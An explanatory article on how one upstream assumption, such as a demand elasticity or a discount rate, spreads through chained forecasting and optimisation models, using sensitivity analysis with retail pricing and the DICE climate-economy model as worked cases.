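# How One Upstream Assumption Spreads Through a Chain of AI Decision Tools

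## What a chain of models is and how one assumption can control it

A chain of models is a sequence of models or tools in which the output of one stage is an input to the next. A stage may be a statistical forecast, an optimisation program, a fixed rule or an AI agent. A handoff is the point where one stage passes its result to the next. In *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) write the smallest chain as two functions, where the first turns an input z₁ into an output q₁ and the second turns q₁ into q₂. Changing z₁ can change q₂, even though the second model has no term for z₁. They call this a "trickle-down" effect and concede that it may look obvious. It is easier to overlook when separate teams own the models and each team sees only the number it receives.

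INFORMS's *Forecasting Personas for Retail* (2025) points out that retail sales forecasts are usually inputs to later decisions about staff, stock and delivery. Suppose a clothing shop runs three tools. A forecasting tool estimates how many jackets will sell at each price. A pricing tool compares full price with 20% off and applies whichever brings in more revenue. A purchasing tool then places the order based on expected sales at that price.

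Suppose a forecasting tool predicts sales of 1,000 jackets at full price and describes shoppers' response to a discount d with a single number, the price elasticity ε, so that sales are 1,000 × (1 − d)^(−ε). If the elasticity is 1.2, a 20% discount raises sales to 1,307 jackets and revenue by 4.6%, so the pricing tool applies the discount and the purchasing tool orders 1,307 jackets. If the elasticity is 0.8, the same discount still raises sales but reduces revenue by 4.4%, so the pricing tool keeps the full price and the purchasing tool orders 1,000. The buyer at the end of the chain sees the order quantity, but not the elasticity or the fact that somebody had to choose it.

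### Four kinds of upstream assumption

An upstream assumption is any value, data point, built-in rule or configuration setting that is fixed before a later stage runs. All four occur in the system that Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, uses to set discounts during sales events. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two main stages. A forecasting model estimates the daily sales of each article at each possible discount. For each article separately, an optimiser then computes the discount that maximises long-term profit plus a weight α times the revenue from the event.

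The Zalando optimiser needs a value, meaning a number that a later stage takes as given, for each unit left unsold when the event ends. The team takes the profit that a separate weekly pricing system predicts for the article over the coming months and divides it by the future inventory to get a constant γ per unit. Long-term profit at discount d is then p(d) + (M − s(1 − R))·γ, where p(d) is the profit during the event, M the stock, s the forecast sales and R the share of sold articles that customers return. A higher γ makes leftover stock worth more and so leads to smaller discounts. Birr and colleagues chose a single constant because it is quick to compute and agrees well with the weekly system, but they acknowledge that it cannot reflect how future discounts would respond to the event's sales. In effect γ is a frozen input, meaning an uncertain input held at one value, so no test shows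 its effect. Even their simulation comparing forecasting methods used the same γ for every method.

Data points are the records from which a stage calculates its output. The Zalando forecast for an article depends on the article's sales over the previous ten days. If the article was out of stock for five of those days, its sales were low for a reason unrelated to demand, and a forecast based on sales alone would be too low. The Zalando model also uses the stock levels for those days, which should help. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a report on a winning method for inventory planning, lists such stockouts among the conditions under which a more accurate forecast does not necessarily lower costs.

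A built-in rule limits what a stage can output, regardless of the data. Zalando's developers constrain the forecast so that a higher discount never lowers predicted demand. This rule is sensible and reduces the number of solutions open to the optimiser. But if a very deep discount put shoppers off, the forecast could not reflect the drop in demand. The optimiser also treats articles as independent, so when shoppers switch from a full-price jacket to a discounted one, it counts the discounted sale but not the lost full-price sale.

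Finally, a configuration setting changes how a stage works. One such setting is the weight α, which Zalando's pricing staff can see because the system computes offers for several values of α and they choose among them. The training loss, the measure of error that the forecasting model minimises while it learns, is much less visible. Birr and colleagues tested its effect on simulated sales data, where they knew the true response to price. They trained two otherwise identical models, one with mean squared error and one with Tweedie loss, which suits data with many zeros. The two forecasts were about equally accurate; the Tweedie model's sales error was 1.8% lower. The optimiser then set discounts from each forecast. With the squared-error model, the predicted profit contribution from the sale was 115% of what a perfect forecast would have given, and the realised contribution was 93%. With the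 Tweedie model, the figures were 94% and 92%. Long-term profit, which the optimiser was maximising in this run, stayed within 0.1% of the perfect-forecast level with either model. The choice of loss therefore affected the reliability of the predicted figures much more than long-term profit, and comparing the forecasts on accuracy alone showed little of either effect.

### How uncertainty passes from stage to stage

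Uncertainty propagation means working out how uncertainty in the inputs becomes uncertainty in the output. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the international reference for measurement, requires a model that links the inputs to the output, any correlations between inputs, and, for each input, either an estimate with its standard uncertainty or a full probability distribution. One method replaces the model with a straight-line approximation and combines the standard uncertainties. The other, the Monte Carlo method, draws the inputs at random from their distributions, runs the model on each draw and collects the outputs. The guide treats the Monte Carlo result as the benchmark for checking the simpler method. It also warns that leaving out an important source of uncertainty can lead to wrong decisions about whether an item meets its specification.

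Most of what follows measures uncertainty by variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. For a stage with input X₁ and output X₂, an identity called the law of total variance divides the variance of the output into two parts:

Var(X₂) = Var(E[X₂|X₁]) + E[Var(X₂|X₁)]

Here E[X₂|X₁] is the average output for a given input. Its variance, Var(E[X₂|X₁]), is the variance the stage inherits, which measures how much the average output changes as the input varies. E[Var(X₂|X₁)] is the variance the stage adds, which is the average scatter in the output when the input is held fixed.

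*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (Péron, Calafiura and colleagues, 2025) starts from this identity, although it swaps the two labels. ACORN reconstructs the paths of particles from the marks they leave in a detector. One neural network scores possible links between marks and drops those below a threshold, another scores the surviving links, and a rule-based program assembles the tracks. The researchers ran the filtering network 100 times on each input, switching off random parts of the network each time. They passed all the resulting sets of links to the second network and recorded how much its scores varied. The rule-based program adds no randomness, so all the uncertainty in its output comes from upstream. Zalando's optimiser also adds no randomness. It returns one answer for a given set of inputs, and that answer doesn't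 show how uncertain the inputs were.

### Dividing the uncertainty among the inputs

Propagation gives the total uncertainty of the output, and sensitivity analysis divides that uncertainty among the inputs that cause it. The simplest version is the one-at-a-time test, in which the analyst changes one input and keeps the others at their default values. This takes little computation but leaves most combinations of inputs untried. A global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together over their whole ranges. Two of its measures recur in the cases that follow, and both assume here that the inputs are independent.

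The first-order index of an input X is

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

For each value X might take, one can hold X there and average the output Y over everything else. These averages form a curve, and S is the variance of that curve as a share of the total variance of Y. Equivalently, S is the fraction by which the variance of Y would fall, on average, if one could fix X (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022, *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*).

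The total index is

T = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

We first measure the variance of Y when only X varies and every other input is fixed. We then average this variance over all the values the other inputs might take and divide by the total variance of Y. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) describes the result as the share of variance that would remain if every input except X could be fixed.

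T includes everything that S includes, plus interactions, which are effects that arise only when X and another input change together. With three inputs, the variance of Y splits into seven shares that add up to one:

1 = S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃

The total index of input 1, T₁, is the sum of every share with a 1 in its label, S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃. The gap between an input's total index T and its first-order index S therefore measures how much of its influence depends on other inputs. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) notes that when the two are close, the first-order indices show the importance of each input almost directly.

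### A worked example with three stages

Let the output of a chain be Y = a·b·c, where each factor comes from a different stage. In the clothing shop, a might be the forecasting stage's estimate of this season's demand relative to last season's, b the pricing stage's estimate of the effect of a planned promotion, and c the purchasing stage's allowance for late deliveries. Y is then the order relative to a normal season. Each factor is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, and has a median of 1, which represents no change. The standard deviations of the logarithms are 0.6 for a and 0.2 each for b and c. One standard deviation above the median on the log scale, a is therefore e^0.6 ≈ 1.82 and b is e^0.2 ≈ 1.22.

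If the logarithm of a lognormal quantity has variance v, the quantity's relative variance (its variance divided by its squared mean) is e^v − 1. Because the factors multiply, the variances of their logarithms add, so the logarithm of Y has variance 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. The relative variance of Y is therefore e^0.44 − 1, or 0.553. For a given a, the average of Y is a times a constant, so the relative variance of that average as a varies is e^0.36 − 1, or 0.433. The first-order index of a is 0.433/0.553, about 0.78.

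Together, b and c explain (e^0.08 − 1)/0.553, or about 0.15, of the variance in Y. The rest involves a, so a's total index is about 0.85. This is about 0.07 higher than its first-order index because a interacts with the other inputs. For example, from the default of Y = 1, raising a by one standard deviation adds 0.82 to Y, and raising b by one standard deviation adds 0.22. Raising both adds 1.23, which is more than the sum, because the promotion multiplies a larger base.

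The middle 90% of outcomes runs from 0.34 to 2.98, a factor of about 3.0 either way.

Now suppose that the team running the last two stages repeats the analysis. It receives a as a single figure, 1, from a system that it does not own, and treats that figure as fixed. The logarithm of Y now has a variance of only 0.08, and the 90% range for Y shrinks to between 0.63 and 1.59, a factor of about 1.6 either way. The variance of Y itself drops to roughly a tenth of its former size, and its mean drops from 1.25 to 1.04 because a no longer has a long upper tail. In the team's analysis, b and c each account for half of the remaining variance.

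| Factor | Standard deviation of logarithm | First-order index, a free | Total index, a free | First-order index, a frozen | Total index, a frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.85 | – | – |
| b | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The team used a global method and calculated its indices correctly, but the indices cover only b and c. Anyone who used them to decide where better data would help would spend the budget on promotions and deliveries, which together explain about 15% of the real variance.

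### When the output triggers a decision

Suppose the shop books an extra production run if Y exceeds 1.5. With all three factors uncertain, the chance of booking the run is 27%. With a frozen at 1, it is about 8%. If a is really one standard deviation high, the chance rises to about 75%, and if a is one standard deviation low, it falls to about 1 in 5,000. The downstream team would report that an extra run is unlikely to be needed, but whether that is true depends almost entirely on a, which its analysis did not vary.

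A flip test checks whether a plausible change in one assumption changes the recommendation, not only the score. With every factor at its default, Y is 1 and the recommendation is not to book. Raising either a or b alone to 1.5 would reverse it. For a, 1.5 is only about 0.7 standard deviations above the default, and the chance of a value at least that high is 25%. For b, it is two standard deviations above, and the chance is about 2%. The same change is more plausible for a than for b, so a flip test requires a judgement about ranges as well as a calculation.

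Medical statisticians use threshold analysis to find how large a bias in the evidence would have to be to change the recommended treatment, and what the new recommendation would be. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* (Caldwell, Ades and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a method that ranks many treatments by combining trials, each of which compares only some of them. The paper tested each pairwise comparison between treatments. In a set of 25 trials of weight-loss diets, low-fat diets ranked best, and six of the ten comparisons could have been wrong by 5 kg in either direction without changing that. But adding 1 kg to another comparison, between low-carbohydrate and moderate diets, changed the recommendation to low-carbohydrate diets. If biases of up to 1 kg are plausible, three of the ten comparisons could change the recommendation. In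 a second set of trials, on osteoporosis drugs, six of sixteen could.

The usual quality ratings of the individual comparisons were unrelated to which ones could change the recommendation. That finding rests on only two sets of trials, and Caldwell and colleagues think that biases as large as their cut-off for the osteoporosis drugs are unlikely for an outcome as easy to verify as a hip fracture. But the reason for the mismatch is general. A quality rating describes one input on its own, while whether that input can change a recommendation also depends on how the calculation uses it and how close the runner-up is. The review *Psychological interventions for harmful gambling* has since used the method to test guideline recommendations.

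### Two senses of "dominant"

An assumption can be dominant because it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the final output or because it can change the final recommendation by itself. In the shop, *a* is dominant in both senses, and its total index is 0.85. If the shop booked an extra run only when *Y* exceeded 10, *a* would still account for 85% of the variance, but the chance of booking would be about 1 in 4,000 and no likely value of *a* would change the decision. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) also made the point that a variable can show high sensitivity and have no effect on which option is best.

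An input can also have no effect on the predicted outcome of the chosen option and still affect which option is best. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) compares three protection systems that cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros to build. Adding the expected damage under each system (5.31, 0.84 and 0.12 million) makes the middle one the cheapest overall. The strength of the 13-million system has no effect on damage under the chosen system, so it explains none of the variance in that damage. Yet there is a 36% chance that learning this strength exactly would change the choice, because the system might be strong enough to be the better buy. For the strength of the chosen system, the chance is only 7%. A sensitivity analysis of the predicted damage under the chosen system would therefore have missed the input that mattered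 more for the choice.

The first-order index does suit decisions about an amount, when the loss grows with the square of the gap between that amount and what turns out to be needed. Straub and colleagues show that the index then equals the value of learning an input as a fraction of the value of learning all of them. An order quantity might roughly fit that description, if ordering too many costs as much as ordering too few. The flip test is the better guide for a yes-or-no rule with a cut-off, which does not fit it.

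### When an assumption is silent

A dominant assumption is silent when neither the information that reaches the later stages nor their own checks reveal its influence. The frozen *a* is silent in this sense. The downstream report contains a range, a ranking of causes and a low chance of acting, all consistent with one another, but nothing about *a*.

Checks on the later stages do little to catch a bad upstream input, because those stages may be working properly. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) includes a simulation in which an upstream service that supplies customer profiles gradually fails, and the share of incomplete responses rises from 4% to 58%. The downstream decision accuracy that a separate team would monitor falls only from 0.87 to 0.84. In another scenario, the first step of a five-step sequence has low confidence, but the four steps built on it have an average confidence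 of 0.875. Any one of those four would pass an accuracy check. These are constructed cases, so they show that the pattern is possible but not how common it is.

Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, a checklist for models that inform policy, observe that most assumptions are implicit and that modellers may forget their own when a model takes a long time to build. They also think modellers probably understate uncertainty more often than they overstate it, since a narrow prediction looks more useful to a client.

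One partial remedy is to pass more than a single number to the next stage. *Building a dynamic inventory optimisation system* (2025) describes Zalando's stock-ordering system, in which the demand forecast is a probability distribution and the next stage simulates many possible outcomes before it recommends an order. Zalando (2026) presents the move away from single-figure "point" forecasts as the way to optimise under uncertainty. If the shop's forecasting stage had passed on the distribution of a, the team downstream would have found the factor of 3.0. But a distribution reflects only the uncertainty that the upstream stage chose to vary. If the forecasters had fixed the elasticity at 1.2, their distribution would be too narrow but would look complete to the team receiving it.

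## The discount rate in climate-economy models

An integrated assessment model joins a model of the economy to a model of the climate, so economists can compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage the cuts would avoid. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the economist William Nordhaus introduced in 1992 and has revised many times. DICE is a single program whose parts form a chain. Economic activity produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming damages the economy. The model then converts the future damage into today's money and calculates a recommended price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide.

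The conversion of future climate damage into a recommended carbon price depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a dollar of damage counts for each year it lies in the future. Changing the rate by half a percentage point can triple the recommended price, and nobody can tell from the price alone which rate was used.

### The chain inside DICE

Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, writes out the equations of the 2016 version. The model calculates world output Y from capital, labour and productivity, and then calculates emissions:

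E = σ(1 − μ)Y + land-use emissions

Here σ is the carbon emitted per dollar of output, and μ is the fraction of emissions that climate policy removes. The climate stage tracks carbon as it moves between the atmosphere, the upper ocean and the deep ocean, and calculates the warming T from the amount in the atmosphere. Its most debated input is climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The best estimate is 3°C and the likely range is 2.5 to 4°C.

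The damage stage converts warming into a share of output lost:

1 − 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

where π₁ and π₂ are constants (other modellers estimate such curves from regional data, as the next case shows). The present-value stage then counts a loss D that occurs t years from now as D/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the extra damage that one more tonne emitted today would cause. In the policy that DICE finds best, the carbon tax equals this figure, provided that μ is not stuck at one of its limits.

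The chain also contains a loop, because damage leaves less output to invest, which lowers later output and emissions. But the discount rate is applied to whatever the climate and damage stages produce. Suppose an extra tonne of emissions does $1 of damage next year, and the yearly damage then grows by 1% a year for 300 years. This damage is worth about $174 today at a discount rate of 1.4%, and about $22 at 5.5%. Damage after the first century makes up 53% of the first figure and about 1% of the second. At the higher rate, errors in the climate stage's projections for the 2150s would therefore barely change the estimate.

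### The Ramsey rule

Most of these models take the discount rate from a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

The pure rate of time preference, δ, is the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. A δ of zero gives a person born in 2126 the same weight as a person alive now. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a person with twice the income gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar; if η is 2, a quarter as much. When g, the growth rate of consumption per person, is positive, future people will be richer than we are, so a high η reduces the weight on climate damage. If g is negative, they will be poorer, and a high η increases the weight.

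The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1% and η at 1. With consumption per person growing by about 1.3% a year, the discount rate r is 1.4%. In the 2007 version of DICE, Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, which gives a rate of 5.5% if consumption grows by 2% a year. *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2014) instead puts his rate at 5%, with an η of 1.5.

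At Stern's rate, $100 of damage in 100 years is worth about $25 today, compared with about 50 cents at 5.5%. Two economists who agreed on every detail of the climate and the damage would still differ by a factor of about 50 on the present value of that damage.

### How far the rate moves the carbon price

Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023), in *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*, replaced the climate stage of DICE with a newer climate model. For each of four pairs of δ and η, they ran the modified DICE with 1,001 sets of climate inputs, chosen to fit observed warming and the ranges that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers plausible. The table gives the median cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2023, in 2020 dollars, and a range that covers the middle 90% of the climates.

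| δ | η | Near-term discount rate | Social cost of carbon | Range across climates | Peak warming | Net-zero CO₂ year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.45 | 3.1% | $26 | $15–44 | 3.1°C | 2129 |
| 0.2% | 1.24 | 2.5% | $84 | $49–142 | 2.5°C | 2096 |
| 0.35% | 0.35 | 1.4% | $439 | $237–934 | 1.8°C | 2077 |
| 0.12% | 0.12 | 0.6% | $1,759 | $821–4,434 | 1.6°C | 2054 |

The cost in the last row is 68 times the cost in the first, while uncertainty about the climate spreads the cost within a row by a factor of three to five. The 68-fold difference somewhat exaggerates the effect of discounting, because in the last two rows Smith and colleagues also assumed less warming from gases other than carbon dioxide. They chose the values of δ and η in those rows to make the model meet the Paris Agreement's temperature targets, and they do not claim that the values make economic sense. Between the first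 two rows, which share the same assumptions about other gases, lowering the rate by 0.6 points more than tripled the cost.

This is enough to pass a flip test. At a 3.1% discount rate, a regulation that cuts emissions at a cost of $60 a tonne fails a cost-benefit test for every climate in the 90% range. At 2.5%, it passes easily with the median climate. Better climate science could not change the result at the higher rate, but a different choice of δ and η could.

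The discount rates in the table are partly outputs, because the analyst sets δ and η but DICE calculates consumption growth. The rates in the first and last rows imply near-term growth of roughly 1% and 4% a year, as one would expect if a more patient planner saves more at the start. The upstream assumptions are therefore δ and η, and the same pair can produce different rates in different models. Smith and colleagues took the second pair from a 2022 study by Rennert and colleagues, where it gives a rate of 2% and a carbon cost of $185. In DICE it gives 2.5% and $84, because growth is faster. Even when Rennert and colleagues used 2.5%, their cost was $118, because they also used a different damage function. Someone who receives a carbon cost labelled "2.5%" therefore still lacks many of the assumptions that determined it.

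The climate range is also wider, relative to the median, at low discount rates. Smith and colleagues suggest this is because high rates discount away the long-term damage, where the climates differ most. The discount rate thus interacts with the climate inputs, in the previous section's sense, by determining how much of their uncertainty reaches the final price.

Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, looked for the same effect in 14,152 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 446 papers. Adding one percentage point to δ lowers the median estimate by $66 per tonne of carbon, or about $18 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The drop is $329 per tonne of carbon at the 95th percentile and $11 at the 5th. For comparison, assuming that 2.5°C of warming costs an extra 1% of world output raises the median by $20. Tol also found that surveyed experts' views on δ are more spread out than the values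 used in papers, which bunch around 0%, 1%, 1.5% and 3%. This bunching means that many of the estimates are not fully independent of one another.

### The Stern–Nordhaus dispute

The Stern Review recommended strong, early cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus used his model to recommend a slow start. Many critics argued that most of the Review's results followed from its low discount rate.

Nordhaus holds that the rate should match what people earn on their investments. If money invested elsewhere returns 5% a year, then spending it on emission cuts that return 1.4% leaves future people worse off than they could have been. Stern replies that the rate expresses how much the present generation values the welfare of later ones, which is an ethical question. Market rates reflect only the choices of people alive today. Stern's δ of 0.1% allows only for the small chance that humanity dies out.

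Nordhaus also argued that one can accept Stern's δ and still match market returns by raising η. As Anderson and colleagues recount, he ran DICE with a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2, which kept the interest rate at about 5%. The social cost of carbon rose, but only to about a tenth of the figure that the Stern Review implies. The disagreement is therefore about r as a whole, and an economist can agree with Stern that future people matter equally without accepting his policy. That position requires a high η, which means that a dollar is worth much less to someone richer. The same η would also support a great deal of redistribution from rich to poor people living now.

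Both sides backed their case with sensitivity analyses, and several other economists joined the exchange. In 2010 Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres reviewed the argument in a paper whose title begins "Sensitivity analysis didn't help". According to Anderson and colleagues, Saltelli and d'Hombres objected that everyone had used one-at-a-time tests, which could not support anyone's conclusions.

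### What one-at-a-time tests leave out

In Nordhaus's own analysis of DICE, the ranking of uncertain inputs depends on how far the analyst moves them. He selected eight inputs as the main sources of uncertainty and moved each one from its central value by one to six standard deviations, holding the others fixed. With every input at its central value, the social cost of carbon in 2005 was $28 per tonne of carbon. Raising climate sensitivity by one standard deviation increased it to $38, and raising productivity growth by one standard deviation increased it to $36. At two standard deviations, productivity growth gave the higher figure, $48 compared with $46 for climate sensitivity. At three, climate sensitivity gave the higher figure again.

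Neither δ nor η, the two parameters at the centre of the dispute, was among the eight, so the analysis meant to find the main drivers of the result held both fixed.

A geometric argument shows how little of the possible ground such tests cover. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, ask the reader to picture every combination of inputs as a point in a cube with sides of length 1, where the centre holds the default values. A one-at-a-time test moves from the centre along one axis, by at most ½ in either direction. No tested point is ever more than ½ from the centre, so all of them lie inside the ball that just touches the faces of the cube. In n dimensions the ball's share of the cube is

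V = π^(n/2) / (Γ(n/2 + 1) · 2ⁿ)

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. With two inputs the share is 79%, and with three it is 52%. With ten it is 0.25%. Nearly all the volume of a ten-dimensional cube is out towards its corners, where several inputs are far from their defaults at once. The test reaches even less than the ball, since it only visits a cross of lines inside it. A ten-input test at minimum and maximum values needs 21 runs, while the cube has 1,024 corners.

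Testing one input at a time leaves combinations of changes untested, so it cannot detect interactions between inputs. This does no harm if the model is linear, because each input then has the same effect whatever the values of the others. If the inputs interact, the untested combinations may hold the most important results. Interactions are likely in DICE, which multiplies output, emissions and damage together and then divides by a power of 1 + r. When Anderson and colleagues varied all eight of Nordhaus's inputs together, using the probability distributions he had assigned, interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for 42% of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61% of the variance in emissions in 2105.

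Saltelli and colleagues also examined how common the practice is. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2017 on models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, and took the twenty most cited in each of 19 subject areas. Of the 280 that qualified, 41% used a global method, 34% changed one input at a time, and 25% were unclear or contained no sensitivity analysis. Only about 7% of the models were clearly linear, the case in which changing one input at a time is enough. The review covered only the most cited papers, so less cited ones may well do worse.

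Some papers, particularly in medicine and economics, used a proper Monte Carlo simulation to find the total uncertainty, then went back to changing one input at a time to explain it. Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons. Changing one input at a time makes it obvious what caused any change in the output, and models crash less often near their default values. Varying every input may also produce a range so wide that the client does not want to see it.

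### Two global analyses of DICE

Most modelling teams can rank a model's inputs from the simulations they already run. Anderson and colleagues varied all 51 inputs of the 2007 version of DICE together in 10,000 runs. The usual way of estimating first-order and total indices takes N(n + 2) runs for n inputs and a sample size of N, which here would mean 530,000 runs. They instead reused the original 10,000, without running the model again.

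They ranked the inputs by the δ measure, which has nothing to do with the δ in the Ramsey rule. Variance is a poor summary when an output has a long tail, as the social cost of carbon does. The δ measure compares whole probability distributions:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ) | dy ]

Here f(y) is the distribution of the output when everything varies, and f(y | Xᵢ) is its distribution when input Xᵢ has a known value. The integral is the area between the two curves, and E averages it over the values Xᵢ can take. The result is 0 if the input and the output are independent, and it cannot exceed 1. If an input determined whether the output fell in the upper or lower half of its distribution and affected nothing else, its δ would be 0.5. δ can be estimated from existing runs by sorting them by the value of Xᵢ, cutting them into slices, and comparing the outputs in each slice with the outputs overall.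 It also works when inputs are correlated, and it stays the same if the output is replaced by its logarithm.

The table shows where six of the 51 inputs ranked for five outputs, with 1 as the most influential.

| Input | Social cost of carbon, 2005 | Emissions, 2105 | Temperature, 2105 | Carbon tax, 2015 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η | 4 | 11 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| δ (time preference) | 9 | 15 | 29 | 10 | 6 |
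| Elasticity of output to capital | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Exponent on warming in the damage function | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Climate sensitivity | 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Initial productivity | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

DICE maximises total welfare, and η has by far the most influence on it. The discounting parameters matter less for the outputs that a government would use. Neither ranks in the top three for the social cost of carbon or the carbon tax, and both have little effect on the temperature in 2105. None of Nordhaus's eight inputs ranked first for any output, so a research programme to improve the data on those eight would have missed the most influential input each time. Three of the eight never reached the top ten.

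The result depends heavily on the ranges given to the inputs, although it appears to contradict the view that the discount rate dominates. Anderson and colleagues had no agreed distributions for most of the 51 inputs, so they let each one vary by 10% on either side of its default. For δ this means 1.35% to 1.65%, and for η it means 1.8 to 2.2. With growth of 2%, the discount rate stays between about 5% and 6%, far above Stern's 1.4%. Anderson and colleagues got consistent results with ranges of 5% and 20%, but even the 20% range only extends the rate to between 4.4% and 6.6%. The ranking compares the effects of equal percentage changes in the inputs. It does not measure how much of the carbon price is due to the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus, because the analysis never included Stern's position.

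The capital input at the top of the first column also complicates the conclusion, because it affects the return on investment and so the trade-off between consuming now and later. Anderson and colleagues found that η interacted more strongly with this input than with any other.

The other analysis used first-order and total indices to study the costs of climate change in DICE under three policies (Butler, Reed and colleagues, 2014, *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models using global sensitivity analysis*). Reed's slides, *Sobol's Method and the DICE Model*, describe an earlier version of the design, with 31 inputs and more than 8 million runs. The team took emission cuts from DICE's optimiser and held them fixed, so that they tested the model and not the optimiser's reaction to each new set of inputs.

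With no significant emissions cuts this century, the exponent in the damage function explained 11% of the variance in total discounted costs by itself and 59% with interactions. Climate sensitivity explained 8% and 46%, and the savings rate 6% and 38%. Ranking the inputs by their individual effects alone would have made them all look minor. Under a policy of staying below 2°C, the savings rate explained the most variance, 34% by itself and 48% with interactions, and the damage exponent no longer stood out. Butler and colleagues found that the most important input also changed over time and with the choice of cost measure.

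They concluded that using expert judgement to shorten the list of inputs before the analysis does real harm, and that the analysis has to account for interactions between the economic and climate parts. An input that seems unimportant alone can matter a great deal in combination with others, and experts have trouble judging this in advance.

The pure rate of time preference could not directly affect these costs because, according to the slides, the team discounted them with the model's own return on capital. A higher savings rate builds up more capital, which normally lowers the return on capital, so discounting may explain part of the savings rate's rank. Neither study is therefore a fair test of the discount rate's importance, but both show that damage and growth assumptions account for a large share of the uncertainty even when the rate barely changes.

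The slides also show how a single run at a model's default values can understate costs. For a policy that aims to keep carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level, costs a century from now were 3.6% of consumption in the default run. The median of all the runs was 6.8%, and only 14% of runs had lower costs than the default.

### Whether the rate is an uncertainty at all

A sensitivity index assumes that an input has a true value that one could learn. Climate sensitivity has one, and more observations will narrow the estimates. But no observation would reveal the right weight for the welfare of people in 2126, at least if Stern is right that δ is an ethical choice. Cai cites a survey of experts whose recommended discount rates had a median of 2%, a mean of 2.27% and a standard deviation of 1.62 percentage points. One could draw rates from that distribution in a Monte Carlo run and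 calculate an index for them, but the index would measure how much the experts disagree, and the average price would not represent any expert's ethical views.

The discount rate is also partly empirical. It depends on a growth forecast that can turn out wrong, and economists can estimate from behaviour how people trade present against future consumption. Tol compared the assumptions in the carbon-cost literature with two surveys of experts and with pooled estimates from experiments. All three suggested that the literature uses too high a δ, which makes the median carbon cost too low by $21 to $90 per tonne of carbon. Pooled estimates of η from behaviour instead implied a cost $52 lower. Nordhaus argues that market returns constrain the whole rate. The two sides disagree partly about whether the rate is mainly a fact to estimate or a value to choose, and ranking the inputs cannot settle that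 question.

The most defensible treatment is probably to keep δ and η out of the random draws, repeat the full analysis for each pair of values that someone seriously defends, and report the results side by side. Readers can then see how the recommendation depends on the ethical choice and how uncertain it is once that choice is made. Smith and colleagues come close to this by describing the discount rate as a dial for the acceptable level of warming.

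Recent work on other uncertainties tends to fix the discount rate instead. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 versions of an integrated assessment model by combining five economic scenarios, two climate models, two treatments of the cost of cutting emissions and five damage functions. They found the best policy for each version, then tested every policy in all 100 and calculated its regret in each, meaning the shortfall in welfare compared with the best policy for that version. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that is best on average across the versions. The choice of damage function and economic scenario accounted for most of the pattern of regret.

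The discount rate could not have appeared among those causes because Rennels and colleagues held δ at 0.5% and η at 1, apart from a side test with δ at 1% and η at 1.5. With growth of 2%, these give discount rates of 2.5% and 4%. Unlike many users of a fixed rate, they say that discount rates are highly consequential, and they leave a fuller analysis to later work.

### The rate in US regulation

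The United States government no longer has a single discount rate for carbon because it no longer has a standard social cost of carbon. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* recounts that an interagency working group published the first common estimates in 2010, using discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. The figure reached $190 a ton under President Biden. In 2025, an executive order by President Trump disbanded the group and withdrew its work.

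In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies how to apply the order. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) limits them to the greenhouse gas analysis that their governing laws plainly require. Clark expects that "few to none" will need to put a dollar value on emissions. He argues that the uncertainties, including the choice of discount rate, are too great and that comparing doubtful dollar figures with firmer ones would mislead the public.

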